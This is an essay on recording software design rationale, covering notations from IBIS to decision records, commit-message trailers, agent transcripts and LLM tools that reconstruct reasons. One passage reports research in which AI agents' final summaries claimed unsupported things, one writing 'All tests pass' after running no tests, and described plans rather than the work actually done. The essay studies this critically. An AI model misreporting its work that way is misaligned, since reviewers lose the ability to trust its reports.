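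This record follows the rules of IBIS. An engineer who asks "why A rather than C?" can find most of the answer in it, though she has to assume that A fits within the limit. She can't answer "why A rather than B?", because A's delay of 20 ms explains that choice only if B was slower, and the record doesn't include B's delay. In Lipton's terms, she can't check whether B had a counterpart to A's advantage. A more thorough team would have added "Against B: its delay is 35 ms", and the record would then have contained both answers, but IBIS doesn't require that entry.

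Rittel might have recorded even less. He called questions that nobody disputed "trivial issues" and left them out. Once the team has agreed on the memory limit and on wanting the shortest delay, choosing among the three caches is arithmetic, so only the dispute about servers would qualify. Leaving out undisputed questions makes sense for someone who wants to promote debate, but it is less helpful to an engineer two years later, because people forget uncontroversial reasons as easily as controversial ones.

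Large networks of issues are also hard to follow on paper. In the mid-1980s Jeff Conklin, a software researcher, read Rittel's work and thought wicked problems explained much of the trouble with software design. He contacted Rittel, learned about IBIS, and with Michael Begeman built gIBIS ("graphical IBIS"), a program that displayed issues, positions and arguments as a map of linked boxes.

### What a decision depends on

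Raymond McCall extended IBIS into the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), which again included undisputed questions. It also replaced Rittel's loose web of links with one main relationship, the *subissue*. One issue is a subissue of another if resolving the second depends on resolving the first. For example, how many storeys a house should have depends on how much land is available, how many people will live there, and whether any of them will have difficulty with stairs. The resulting structure resembles a computer program in which one routine calls others. PHI projects typically had 200 to 400 issues.

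McCall thought designers would reason better if they raised more subissues. A cache team following this advice would ask what its choice depended on, and someone might then ask whether the company planned to sell the product. That question would give the team a chance to notice the problem with C's licence.

Some subissues help designers generate options rather than evaluate them. In an example from Dutoit and colleagues, designers ask how other programs have displayed several screens of information. The answers, such as scrolling or a stack of cards, suggest possible designs without settling the choice. If the team records such questions, a later reader can see where it looked for options and get some idea why a particular alternative was not among them.

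### Making the criteria explicit

Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), the notation of MacLean, Young and colleagues, has a narrower scope. Every question must be about a feature of the thing being designed, and every option is a possible feature. One of their examples is how to display a scroll bar. It could stay fixed to the edge of the window or stay hidden until the cursor passes over the edge. Designers must then write down their *criteria*, which are the properties they want, and link the options to them. Each link, called an *assessment*, is positive if the option does well on that criterion and negative if it does badly. Designers can also attach arguments to any element, particularly assessments.

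QOC users usually draw a diagram, but a table holds the same information. Suppose the cache team counts any delay under 25 ms as short.

| Option | Short delay | Fits in 512 MB |
|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | + | + |
| B | − | + |
| C | + | − |

To answer "why A rather than B?", a reader looks for a criterion on which A has a plus and B has a minus, which here is delay. For "why A rather than C?", the criterion is memory. This is close to applying Lipton's difference condition by eye, and it works because the team had to assess the rejected options as well as the chosen one. These differences appear in IBIS only if someone happens to mention them in an argument.

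The signs are crude, though. A and C both get a plus for delay, which hides the 5 ms the team gave up by rejecting C. B's minus also looks just like C's, although B lost a comparison and C broke a fixed limit. If the team added "uses little memory" as a criterion, B would do better on it than A, and the signs alone would not show why delay mattered more. The team could record all of this in arguments attached to the assessments, but then a reader again depends on what someone chose to write.

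Explicit criteria also help when someone adds a criterion late. Suppose a sales manager sees the table and asks whether the company may resell the product with each cache inside it. The table gains a third column, and somebody has to read all three licences to fill it in. In IBIS, someone could record "C's licence forbids resale" as an argument against C without checking A's licence. SCRAM, a method for finding out what users need from a system, relies on this kind of prompting by showing end users a mock-up and a QOC chart that compares it with alternatives. Dutoit and colleagues report that showing several options led to more discussion and brought out more kinds of information.

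But someone may add a good reason to a QOC analysis after the decision, so a third column does not show that the licence influenced the choice. A record made during the meeting is better evidence of the reasons that influenced the choice, since the licence would appear in it only if a participant brought it up. Using IBIS does not ensure that the record is made at the time, however. Dutoit and colleagues point out that people have often used IBIS, like QOC, to construct a logical argument with no trace of how the discussion went.

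QOC's narrow scope also excludes some questions that designers need to ask. In one study, software designers wondered whether a long queue was caused by people going through the normal steps or by people adding options to other services. Neither answer is a feature of a design, and MacLean and colleagues acknowledge that QOC is weak on such questions. Designers using IBIS would record this one as another issue.

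### Claims and requirements

Jintae Lee's Decision Representation Language (DRL) covers everything in QOC under different names. Its decision problems, alternatives and goals correspond to QOC's questions, options and criteria. In place of QOC's plus, designers use a link to assert that an alternative achieves a goal, and they can argue about that link with *claims*, which can support, deny or presuppose other claims. A claim's plausibility (how likely it is to be true) and degree (how far it is true) together determine its evaluation.

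The extra detail would help in two situations from the cache example. If B's 35 ms came from a badly configured test, a colleague who suspected this could give the claim a low plausibility, and a later reader would know to repeat the test. The claim that C uses too much memory presupposes that the servers can spare only 512 MB. When the company buys bigger servers, an engineer can see that this objection no longer holds.

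DRL still covers only decisions. Lee and his co-author Lai accept that it leaves out deliberation about how to come up with alternatives, which PHI can represent.

RATSpeak extends DRL by including requirements in the arguments for and against each alternative. These requirements can be functional (what the system must do) or non-functional (such as how fast it must be). RATSpeak is the notation used by SEURAT, a tool that lets programmers record rationale in the environment where they write code. SEURAT also checks the rationale for inconsistencies and omissions. If the cache team had recorded "the company must be able to resell the product" as a requirement, they could have argued against C on the grounds that its licence violated that requirement. But in the original story nobody wrote the requirement down, so SEURAT could not have detected the conflict.

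Despite these differences, the notations have a great deal in common. Dutoit and colleagues think that designers could profitably combine them.

### Who does the recording, and when

Choosing a notation doesn't settle how the rationale gets recorded in it. Lee (1997) complained in *Design rationale systems* that most computer systems for design rationale ignored practical concerns such as cost. He distinguished five ways of producing a rationale, which differ in where they place the work.

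With *record and replay*, designers capture the discussion as it unfolds, for example in a shared database, by email or in a video conference. The notation has to be fairly simple, because a rich one takes too much effort and interrupts them. With *reconstruction*, a team keeps raw material such as video, and someone structures it later. Reconstruction lets the designers work undisturbed and gives the person who structures the material time to think, but it is expensive, and that person's biases can affect the result.

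A rationale can also be a *methodological by-product*. The designers follow a method whose steps leave a rationale behind, as when a tool records which earlier decisions and documents went into each new one. This takes them little extra effort, but someone first has to devise a method that produces the right information and that designers are willing to follow. *Rationale as a By-Product* (2006) describes an approach that saves designers time but requires careful preparation and custom recording software, which stores masses of data to capture a small amount of valuable rationale.

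In the *apprentice* approach, a program watches the designer and asks a question when it cannot explain an action or when the action conflicts with its own knowledge. ClearFairy, a recent system that questions web designers about their work, takes a similar approach. The designer has to explain only the surprising choices, but in Lee's day someone first had to build a large knowledge base so the program could identify them. Language models have presumably made that step much easier.

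The fifth way is *automatic generation*, in which a program works out the rationale from a history of the design work and formal knowledge of the subject. The designers do nothing extra and the explanations stay up to date, but preparing the knowledge takes a lot of work. Thomas Gruber and Daniel Russell argued for a version of this approach in *Generative Design Rationale*. They predicted that structured note-taking might be inadequate, and proposed constructing explanations on request from background knowledge and information captured during design. According to Dutoit and colleagues, Gruber and Russell reasoned that every notation presupposes which information will matter, and that no stored collection could cover every question people later ask.

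They have a point, since nobody can list all the foils in advance. A program with a good model of the product could work out what would happen with cache C, or with a fourth cache the team never saw. But it would have much more trouble discovering that the lead engineer dropped C on the first day because of its licence, unless something she did at the time left a trace.

### The burden on designers

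Designers have mostly declined to record their arguments. Dutoit and colleagues wrote in 2006 that design rationale had not found lasting use in real projects. The successes often depended on special circumstances, such as an enthusiast on the team who kept the practice going.

Part of the difficulty is the mental work of recording. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) describes a study of software designers learning to use QOC on paper. The designers had to handle four mental tasks at once: separating ideas that someone had expressed together, deciding what type each idea was, giving it a short name, and linking it to the rest. Suppose an engineer says of cache C, "It's faster, but it won't fit, and can we even ship it?" In QOC that is two assessments and a new criterion. By the time she has named and linked them, her colleagues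 may be discussing something else.

The people who record design rationale are often not the ones who benefit from it. Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups, argued that such systems tend to fail for that reason. A designer spends an hour on a record that may help a stranger in five years. Grudin's argument is strongest for companies that develop products for the open market. Most such products fail commercially, and he said that up to 90% of projects are never completed. Recording rationale doesn't help a project that fails, and the time spent on it could make failure more likely.

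Recording may also make the design worse. The philosopher Donald Schön distinguished the skilled, intuitive part of designing from the reflection that takes over when intuition fails. A designer can't do both at once, so Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues concluded that asking for explicit arguments during intuitive work would disrupt it. Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003) recall in *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* that many users of gIBIS and other early tools felt impeded by having to sort their thoughts into separate named boxes, and found a structure hard to change once they had built it. A 1994 survey found rather weak evidence that the tools were usable or useful, given the effort that had gone into building them.

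Some designers also resist recording their reasons because they don't want their managers or the public to know the real ones. A written argument can also give opponents something to attack, or turn up in a lawsuit. A formal record may therefore omit the reasons that actually decided the design. A designer who chose a supplier to please his boss will probably write down something about quality, and that will fit into IBIS or QOC as easily as the real reason would.

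Researchers disagreed about how to respond. Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall wanted to let designers enter their reasoning informally, without a formal structure. MacLean and colleagues defended the extra effort. McCall's group tried to reduce it by collecting the recurring issues, answers and arguments in one field, such as house design, so that designers had only to add what was missing and record their decisions. This works only where there is previous work to draw on, and it is hard to reconcile with Rittel's belief that every wicked problem is essentially unique. Dutoit and colleagues say that designers have resisted recording their reasoning whatever the notation, so a better notation is unlikely to be enough.

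### Giving the work to a facilitator

Conklin responded by no longer asking designers to do the recording. In the early 1990s he and his colleagues turned the ideas behind gIBIS into a commercial product, QuestMap. A few organisations used it heavily for long periods, but it eventually failed in the market. Conklin and colleagues concluded that structuring ideas this way was "a whole new literacy", about as hard to acquire as fluency in a language. Few teams under pressure would persist long enough to benefit.

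In *dialogue mapping*, the technique that Conklin developed from this experience, one trained person does the structuring. This facilitator listens to the meeting and builds an IBIS map on a screen that everyone can see. She adds each question, answer and argument as it comes up, and checks with the group that she has understood it. When the engineer asks whether the company can even ship C, the facilitator adds an issue about the licence, and the others can see that nobody has resolved it. The participants barely need to learn the notation. (Conklin and colleagues note that the method became practical partly because projectors became bright enough for a well-lit room.)

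Compendium, the open-source successor to QuestMap, supports this way of working. The same issue or decision can appear in several maps, and correcting it in one corrects it in all of them. Facilitators can attach documents and web pages. They can also start from a template of standard questions and leave it when the discussion goes somewhere unexpected.

The method is meant to overcome Grudin's objection by benefiting people during the meeting. Participants can see that the others have heard their point, and they build a shared understanding of the problem. Some users also report less repetition and fewer digressions. The team therefore has its own reason to make the map, whether or not it helps anyone years later.

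This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about interruption, though it mostly shifts the effort to the facilitator. Buckingham Shum and colleagues define the capture problem partly as getting good rationale without employing dedicated scribes, and a facilitator is a kind of scribe, though a more useful one. They accept that someone has to put in the effort at some point. The method's advocates also built the tools, and they rely heavily on their own case studies. Software may take over some of the facilitator's work. In 2021 researchers described D-Agree, an online discussion platform that uses AI to sort people's sentences into issues, ideas, pros and cons as they write.

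A map on a shared screen does little to encourage a designer to reveal reasons he is hiding. It also records only what people say in meetings. If the lead engineer reads C's licence at her desk and drops C, there is no discussion to map. She is unlikely to open an IBIS tool to record that decision, but she might write a few lines in a decision record.

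## The case for short decision records kept with the code

An *architecture decision record* is a short text file in which a software team explains one important decision. Michael Nygard coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a blog post he wrote in the form of such a record.

Nygard had in mind a developer who joins a project late and comes across a puzzling decision. If she can't find the reasons, she can only accept the decision blindly or change it blindly. Accepting it may preserve something that no longer makes sense, and changing it may break a requirement that nobody has tested yet. He thought long design documents wouldn't help her because nobody reads them or keeps them up to date.

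His format has a title and four parts:

- *Context*: the circumstances that bear on the decision, including political and social ones, in neutral language.
- *Decision*: the team's response, in full sentences that begin "We will".
- *Status*: "proposed" or "accepted", and later perhaps "deprecated" or "superseded".
- *Consequences*: everything that follows from the decision, good or bad.

The record should fit on one or two pages. The team gives it a number and stores it in the project's repository, alongside the code. If the team reverses the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it "superseded".

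Nygard's colleagues had used the format for about three months when he published the post. He reports that the six to ten developers who had worked on projects that used it all appreciated the context. This is encouraging, but three months is too short to show whether a record helps someone who reads it years later.

### Adding the rejected options

Nygard's format has no heading for alternatives. Writers can mention them under "context", but a record can fill all four parts without them. *Context Matters* (Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar, 2026) includes an example record in which a team adopts Jest, a program for testing code, because it is fast, has a mature ecosystem and works well with the team's other technologies. The record names no other testing program, so a reader can't apply Lipton's difference condition to any of these reasons.

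*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) attributes the popularity of Nygard's format to how easy it is to adopt, and notes that it is less expressive for complex decisions. Several other templates include the alternatives. The *Y-statement*, in the ADR GitHub organization's *Architectural Decision Records*, fits a decision into one sentence, and its long form has slots for the neglected options and the accepted downside. For the cache, the sentence might be: "Facing slow data fetches, we decided for cache A and neglected B and C, to achieve a short delay, accepting 400 MB of memory use, because B is slower and C's licence forbids resale."

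Markdown Architectural Decision Records (MADR), a longer template, has a section called "Considered Options" and an optional section for the advantages and disadvantages of each option. MADR co-author Olaf Zimmermann, writing as ZIO (2022) in *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled*, advises teams to list only options that could solve the problem, since pseudo-alternatives don't help the reader, and to describe them at the same level of abstraction. He has seen teams compare a technology with a product. The software writer Martin Fowler, in *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), also recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons, but wants the record to fit on about a page.

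A decision record can list the options and still give reasons that don't distinguish between them. *Use Markdown Any Decision Records*, from the reference manager JabRef, explains why the developers adopted MADR. They considered Nygard's template, Y-statements, other templates, and having no fixed format. The first reason they give is that implicit assumptions should be made explicit. That is a good reason to keep records, but Nygard's template would also make assumptions explicit, so this reason doesn't explain why they chose MADR instead.

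In the version of the cache story where the lead engineer dropped C because of its licence, her record, in Nygard's format with a list of options added, could look like this:

> **12. Use cache A**
>
> *Status:* Accepted.
>
> *Context:* We want the shortest possible delay. The servers can spare 512 MB for the cache. The company plans to sell the product with the cache included.
>
> *Considered options:* A (20 ms, 400 MB), B (35 ms, 100 MB), C (15 ms, 900 MB).
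>
> *Decision:* We will use cache A. I ruled out C on the first day because its licence forbids resale. We found later that it also needs 388 MB more than the limit. B fits, but A is 15 ms faster.
>
> *Consequences:* A takes 300 MB more than B. We give up the 5 ms that C would have saved. If the memory limit goes up, the licence still rules out C.

A later engineer who raises the memory limit can learn from this record not to switch to C. She can also tell that the licence was the actual reason for the decision and that the memory figure came afterwards. But neither template has a field for that distinction, so it is recorded only because the lead engineer chose to write "on the first day" and "later".

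The longer templates also take more work. In *One Size Fits All?*, Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) had 33 software engineering students write one record with Nygard's template and another with MADR, a week apart. The median overall score was about 0.8 for Nygard's template and about 0.7 for MADR, but several students thought MADR explained the reasons for a decision more fully.

The scoring favoured short templates. It combined how long students took, how often they consulted the instructions, how objective the template seemed to them, whether they would recommend it, and whether they could identify the parts for context, decision and consequences, which are Nygard's own headings. Nobody tested whether a later reader could work out why the writer had rejected an option, the task a list of options should help with most.

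### How many projects keep records

For *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (2023), Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for text files that contained the word "decision" and had a word such as "adr" or "design" in their path. They then checked the results by hand, which left 921 repositories with at least one decision record, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026). The search could not find records in private repositories or on internal websites, so it is a poor guide to what companies do.

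Adoption was low, although the number of repositories with records rose every year. About half of those repositories held only one to five records, which Buchgeher and colleagues take to mean that many teams tried the practice without adopting it. In projects that used records more systematically, two or more people usually wrote them over a longer period. Most repositories used Nygard's template, which has no list of options.

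Gupta and colleagues later cleaned this collection and kept 750 repositories with more than 4,500 records in total, or about six each. Fewer than 2% had more than 25 records. A low count doesn't always mean that a team gave up, since a small project may make only three decisions that deserve a record, but that is unlikely to explain the low counts in half of the repositories.

In *Architecture Decision Records*, Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) returned to the same 921 repositories to study the effects of keeping records. The features they measured, such as a record's length and how often people updated it, had mostly small correlations with project quality. Their measures of quality included "code smells" (signs of poor structure) and the time developers took to resolve reported problems. This is weak evidence against decision records, because a record can help without changing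 either measure. For example, a record that stops an engineer from switching to cache C saves the company from a legal dispute.

Their other main finding, which is more worrying, is that about 63% of 5,800 records entered the repository with the status "accepted" or an equivalent, so the files don't show a time when the decision was still open. Some of these teams may have debated the options elsewhere and written the record soon afterwards. Others may have made the choice first and looked for reasons when somebody asked for a document. Readers can't tell from the status alone which happened.

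Nogueira and colleagues describe a case study in which Ahmeti and colleagues introduced decision records to a company and surveyed its developers before and after. The developers became more satisfied with their documentation practices and relied less on individual memory. The study had no comparison group, though, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention the researchers gave to documentation.

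### Reasons in the commit message

Teams write architecture decision records only for their larger decisions. Developers make far more small decisions, such as having a function retry a failed request three times, and nobody writes a page to explain those. Stetsenko (2026) proposes in *Lore* to record these small decisions in commit messages. In Git, a program that keeps a project's history, developers save each change as a *commit* with a message attached. The message can end with *trailers*, labelled lines that other programs can search.

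Lore, which Stetsenko published in March 2026, is a set of standard labels for these trailers. "Constraint" marks a rule that shaped the decision, "Rejected" an alternative and the reason against it, and "Directive" an instruction to whoever changes the code next. Other labels cover confidence, how easily the team can reverse the change, and what the author did and didn't test. All the labels are optional. In Stetsenko's example, a developer stops a program from silently logging users out. One alternative the developer rejected was to let each login last 24 hours, which would have violated a security policy.

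The cache decision would fit in a few lines:

```
Cut fetch delays without exceeding the memory limit

Constraint: Cache may use at most 512 MB
Constraint: Company must be able to resell the product
Rejected: Cache B | 15 ms slower than A
Rejected: Cache C | licence forbids resale
Directive: Read the licence before replacing A
```

Stetsenko argues that separate files go out of date as the code changes, whereas a commit message stays attached to the change it describes. This makes the reasons easy to find but mistakes hard to correct. If B's 35 ms came from a badly configured test, the message will still contain the wrong figure, and a developer can only add a correction to a later commit. With a separate record, the developer can at least mark it "superseded" and link to its replacement. Stetsenko accepts that separate records remain better for decisions that affect many parts of a system.

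Nobody has yet shown that Lore helps. Stetsenko proposes an experiment in which two teams spend six months on the same project, one using Lore and the other ordinary commit messages. He would measure, among other things, how often AI agents succeed at their tasks and how often someone proposes an approach that the team has already rejected. The paper reports no results. Even if someone ran the experiment, comparing two teams could not separate the effect of Lore from differences between the teams.

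### Keeping the whole conversation

When a programmer works with an AI agent, much of the discussion already exists as text. Entire, an open-source tool from 2026, automatically captures the programmer's prompts and the agent's responses, commands and file changes. When someone makes a commit, the tool stores this material as a *checkpoint* and puts the checkpoint's ID in the commit message.

An experimental command traces a line of code to the prompt and session that produced it. This works well for "why is this here?" but less well for "why isn't C here?", because a rejected option has no line of code to start from. The programmer would have to look up the line that loads cache A and hope that someone mentioned C in that session. She could also search past sessions for C by name if she already had it in mind.

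A transcript can preserve evidence that a short record leaves out. Suppose the agent ran the speed tests on the caches. The record contains only B's 35 ms, but the transcript would also include the command and settings that produced it, so an engineer could spot the bad configuration. But a transcript, like a map of a meeting, omits anything the lead engineer did alone at her desk, such as reading C's licence and dropping C.

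It would also be long. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had made their checkpoints public. The sessions contain 11.6 million logged events, an average of more than 600 each. *AgentLogs* (2026), a larger collection from GitHub's own agent platform, has 75.6 million entries from 635,886 sessions, or about 119 each. For comparison, the human-written decision records that Gupta and colleagues studied average 527 tokens (words or pieces of words), less than a page and a half.

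Even a full transcript often lacks the agent's reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined an earlier release of the *SWE-chat* data with 5,851 sessions. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any of the text that a model produces while "thinking", and the median length of those passages was 40 characters. The current release has reasoning from more than 6,600 sessions, but this text may not show the reasons the agent acted on.

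| | Full transcript | Short record |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Has nearly everything the person and agent typed or ran, but nothing they did elsewhere | Has only what the writer selected, which can include a reason from outside the session |
| Length | Often hundreds of events | Usually a page or two, or a few lines in Lore |
| Ease of search | Needs a search tool, and a search may return many irrelevant passages | Easy to scan, with rejected options under one heading if the template has it |
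| Who checks it | Software captures it, so nobody needs to check the wording, but someone must interpret it | The writer or a reviewer must check that the reasons are right |

A team can keep both the record and the transcript, reading the record first and opening the transcript only to check a doubtful figure. Stetsenko thinks of the transcript as raw material from which someone extracts the constraints and rejected alternatives. Entire can also have a language model summarise each checkpoint under headings such as intent, outcome and open items, but it has no heading for rejected options. The programming assistant *Aporia* instead keeps decisions in a structured record that both the programmer and the agent can edit.

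Transcripts also raise a privacy problem. If the repository is public, anyone can read them by default, and Entire warns that its automatic removal of passwords and other secrets may miss some. Designers who already hesitate to write down their real reasons will probably be more careful about what they type to an agent if they know strangers can read it.

### When the agent writes the record

Grudin objected that designers do the recording while others benefit. Stetsenko replies that an agent can write the record, because it already has the context of a decision when it makes a commit. People then only have to review the record, though he admits that they may approve poor records without reading them properly.

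Agents can write the text of a decision record. Gupta and colleagues gave four language models the title of a real record and asked them to write the rest. With only the title, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1,123 tokens, about twice the length of the human records. With the project's three previous records as examples, it averaged 680 tokens and its wording was closer to the human version. But the models had taken no part in these decisions and had no account of the discussions, so any reasons they gave were informed guesses, however much the text resembled a real record.

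An agent that has a record of the discussion should do better. *GADR* (2026) describes a system that writes decision records from meeting transcripts. Students checked 55 of the decisions it extracted from their own projects and agreed with 52. But in the record for a shooting game, the system wrote that the network should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Neither figure came from the meeting, and an outsider would find it hard to notice the mistake. A later engineer could easily take those figures for requirements and reject a cheaper design because of them.

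Agents' accounts of their own work have gaps too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the message an agent writes at the end of a session with the log of what it did. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary leaves things out, but some claims had no support in the log. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it ran no tests.

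When an agent departed from its plan, its final message also tended to resemble the plan more than the work it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this by comparing types of action, such as reading or editing a file, so their result doesn't directly concern reasons. But it suggests that an agent that set out to install cache B and switched to A halfway through might write a design record describing a comparison that never took place.

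Somebody has to check the records an agent writes, so the total time spent on records can go up even though each one takes less. Suppose a developer needs 20 minutes to write a record and 4 minutes to check one. Writing five a month takes her 100 minutes. If an agent instead writes one for each of the month's 100 commits, checking them all takes her 400 minutes. With these invented figures, she saves time only if the agent writes fewer than 25 a month.

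Reviewers are already struggling with the amount of code that agents produce. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI-assisted work had increased the burden of review, partly because there were more proposed changes and each was larger. They said this could tire reviewers and lead to skipped reviews. Developers who used AI for reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. Reviewers seem unlikely to also read a list of rejected alternatives carefully for every commit.

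*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues, more radically, that agents should take over review because humans cannot keep pace with them and human review turns into a formality under time pressure. This would partly work for decision records. A second agent could measure B's delay again, read C's licence, and compare the record with the transcript. It would probably have caught the invented figures for the shooting game. But it could not confirm a reason that the lead engineer had never told anyone.

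People also have a reason to do some of the writing themselves. Fowler thinks the most valuable effect of a decision record may be that writing it clarifies the team's thinking and brings disagreements into the open. A team that approves an agent's finished draft is likely to lose much of this. Sdlicit, a system built by Krijgsman and colleagues, tries to avoid this loss by leading the engineer through a decision record field by field and challenging her assumptions. She has to state and defend her intent before implementation begins. This deliberately gives up some of the time an agent could have saved.

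A compromise that takes less work is to review some parts of a record more closely than others. *A-SAW* (Klatt and Di Grazia, 2026) tested a workflow in which an agent drafts architecture documents and a person must approve each one. The drafts were better and more consistent than documents written without the workflow. Even so, 11 of the 13 participants would not accept output that no human had reviewed, and one warned that polished drafts might tempt reviewers to skip the check. Klatt and Di Grazia recommend reviewing most closely the points where the agent had to infer something from outside the repository. In the cache record, those would be the company's plan to sell the product and the lead engineer's reason for dropping C.

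## The case for reconstructing the reasons afterwards

An engineer deciding whether to replace cache A needs to know whether A is still the right choice, and she may not care how the team came to choose it. A clear argument written last week could help her more than an accurate record of a muddled meeting two years ago.

In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), the software engineers Parnas and Clements argued that nobody designs software by deriving it step by step from a statement of requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn many details only while building, and some of these invalidate earlier decisions. People also bring favourite ideas from previous projects, or reuse old software because it is cheaper. To give readers a clear version, they therefore recommended "faking" a rational process by writing the documents that the team would have produced if it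 had worked in the ideal order. When designers find a mistake, they correct the document and everything that depends on it. If a later change makes a document wrong, they rewrite it as if the change had been part of the original design.

They compared this to mathematics. A mathematician's first proof is often tortured, and the published one may look very different, because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how anyone discovered it. Similarly, readers of software documentation want to understand the programs, "not to relive their discovery".

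The comparison with a proof is limited. A reader can check a published proof line by line without knowing its history, but can't check that cache A was the best choice without knowing which alternatives existed and what the company wanted. If the document doesn't mention C, a reader can't tell whether the team rejected it or never saw it. Parnas and Clements seem to have recognised this problem, since they departed from their ideal in one respect by recording every alternative they had considered and rejected, with their reasons for doing both. They also wanted designers to write the documents during the project, because people who write them near the end take the major decisions for granted and record small details instead. So their argument supports tidying up the reasons more than it supports leaving them until later.

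A better argument for reconstructing reasons later is that it can save time. A team that records its reasons as it goes must do so for every decision, although nobody will ever question most of them, while a team that reconstructs them does the work only when someone asks. Suppose a record takes 20 minutes to write and a reconstruction takes 80. Recording 100 decisions takes 2,000 minutes, so reconstruction takes less time if people ask about fewer than 25 of them.

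### Searching what developers left behind

The 20 minutes is invented, but the 80 is close to what researchers needed by hand. Sun and colleagues, who traced the reasons for the OkHttp change, studied 63 commits from five open-source Java projects. For each commit they collected the message, linked discussions, code reviews and code comments, which came to 3,088 sentences. Two annotators marked the sentences that gave part of the rationale. The work took about 83 hours, or 79 minutes per commit, including the time to settle disagreements and write summaries. The annotators labelled every sentence and didn't know the code well, so a developer on the project who wanted a single answer would probably be quicker.

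The annotators found a stated goal for 61 of the 63 commits, an explanation of why anyone wanted the change for 34, and alternatives for only 9. Only 20 sentences described an alternative, and none of them was in a commit message. Twelve were in issue threads, five in discussions of proposed changes, and three in code reviews. No sentence stated a constraint like the cache team's memory limit or the company's plan to resell the product.

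These counts may understate how often developers write down alternatives to larger decisions, because Sun and colleagues excluded unusually large commits and did not search chat logs or mailing lists. Many small changes also have no serious alternative to record.

Sun and colleagues then built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to do the same work. It collects the texts linked to a commit, labels each sentence as a goal, a need, an alternative or none of these, and writes a short summary under each heading. To reduce random errors, it labels the sentences three times and takes a majority vote. They tested it on 50 commits that they had not used to develop it. Argus found 93.2% of the rationale the annotators had marked (its *recall*), and 51.4% of the labels it gave were correct (its *precision*).

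Those averages hide a large difference between goals and alternatives. In this table, the last two columns cover only the 50 test commits.

| Part of the rationale | Commits that documented it, out of 63 | Sentences Argus found | Sentences Argus labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 61 | 105 of 110 | 32 |
| Need | 34 | 51 of 56 | 79 |
| Alternatives | 9 | 8 of 10 | 44 |

Argus found most of the alternatives, but fewer than one in six of the sentences it labelled as alternatives described one. In the OkHttp discussion, it counted a suggested workaround as an alternative to the change, even though someone had replied that the app already included it. In another project, it labelled an option as rejected although the developers had adopted it.

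These mistakes carried over into the summaries. For nine commits, Argus wrote a summary of the rejected alternatives when the annotators had found none. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for how much of the documented rationale it covered, and gave these nine a 1. The average for alternatives was 2.1 over 14 commits, so the other five, which had real alternatives, must have averaged about 4. Argus therefore does fairly well when somebody has written the alternatives down. But a reader can't distinguish those five summaries from the other nine without going back to the original discussions.

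Argus runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, which found eight of the ten sentences about alternatives. Sun and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2, which found five, and Gemini 3 Flash, which found six. Ten sentences are too few to rank the models. Rewriting the instructions to suit GPT-5.2 reduced its false alternatives from 23 to 13, but it still found only five real ones. Both models now have more capable successors, which may well make fewer of these mistakes.

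A better model could not do much about the other 54 commits, though, because none of the texts the researchers collected contained an alternative. Even a perfect tool could only report that it found none, and the reader still wouldn't know whether the developers had thought of only one solution or had discussed three over lunch. If the lead engineer told nobody why she dropped cache C, no search could find her reason.

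Programmers liked the summaries anyway. Twelve of them rated Argus's summaries of commits they had not seen before. In 29 of 35 ratings they agreed that the summary helped them understand why the developers had made the change, and in 30 of 35 that it could save effort. But they were comparing it with the commit message and code alone, and the researchers did not measure how long the programmers took or check whether they had understood the reasons correctly. Someone new to a change can't easily tell a true reason from a false but plausible one, although one participant did notice that a summary didn't match its commit. Three participants asked for links from each summary to its sources. Argus already stores the information needed for these links, and adding them would probably help more than any improvement in the writing.

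### Asking a model to supply the reasons

A language model can also propose reasons when there is no discussion to search. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 100 software architecture decisions, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. They asked five models to give reasons for each decision and compared the answers with those given by human experts. They tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a group of five cooperating AI agents.

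Depending on the method, the models' lists included 63% to 72% of the experts' reasons, but only about 27% of the reasons on the lists matched one of the experts'. If an expert gave three reasons, a model with these scores would give about eight, two of which the expert had also mentioned. Zhou and colleagues judged most of the additional reasons helpful and 1.6% to 3.2% potentially misleading. By this measure, the 27% precision is not much of a fault, since the experts had not tried to list every good reason.

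The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two small open models, all now far out of date. Repeating the test with current models would require new decisions, because a model trained on the old discussions might repeat the experts' answers from its training data. Zhou and colleagues used only material from May 2023 onwards for this reason. They noted that including GPT-4o, which has a later training cut-off, would have left only 28 suitable Stack Overflow posts. A current model would probably match more of the experts' reasons, which would make its output a better justification but not necessarily a more accurate record of why the decision was made.

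In the two versions of the cache story, one team rejected C for its memory use and the other for its licence. If someone gives a model the specifications and licences of all three caches and asks why the team chose A rather than C, a good model will list both reasons. It will give the same answer for both teams because it has the same information about each, so the answer is no evidence of which story is true. A more capable model would write a better list, but the list would still be the same for both teams.

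The study did not really test whether the models could recover the reasons behind past decisions. Someone answering a question on Stack Overflow usually hasn't made the decision and is explaining why the asker should adopt a design. The experts' reasons in that half of the data are therefore mostly justifying reasons. Zhou and colleagues also included only decisions whose reasons somebody had written down, so their results don't show how well a model would do on undocumented decisions, where a team would most want help.

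An engineer replacing A may need only a good list of justifying reasons. But a manager who uses the same list to judge the team's work may credit the team with a check it never made. Teams could avoid some of this confusion by labelling reconstructed reasons as such and recording the date and the material the model was given.

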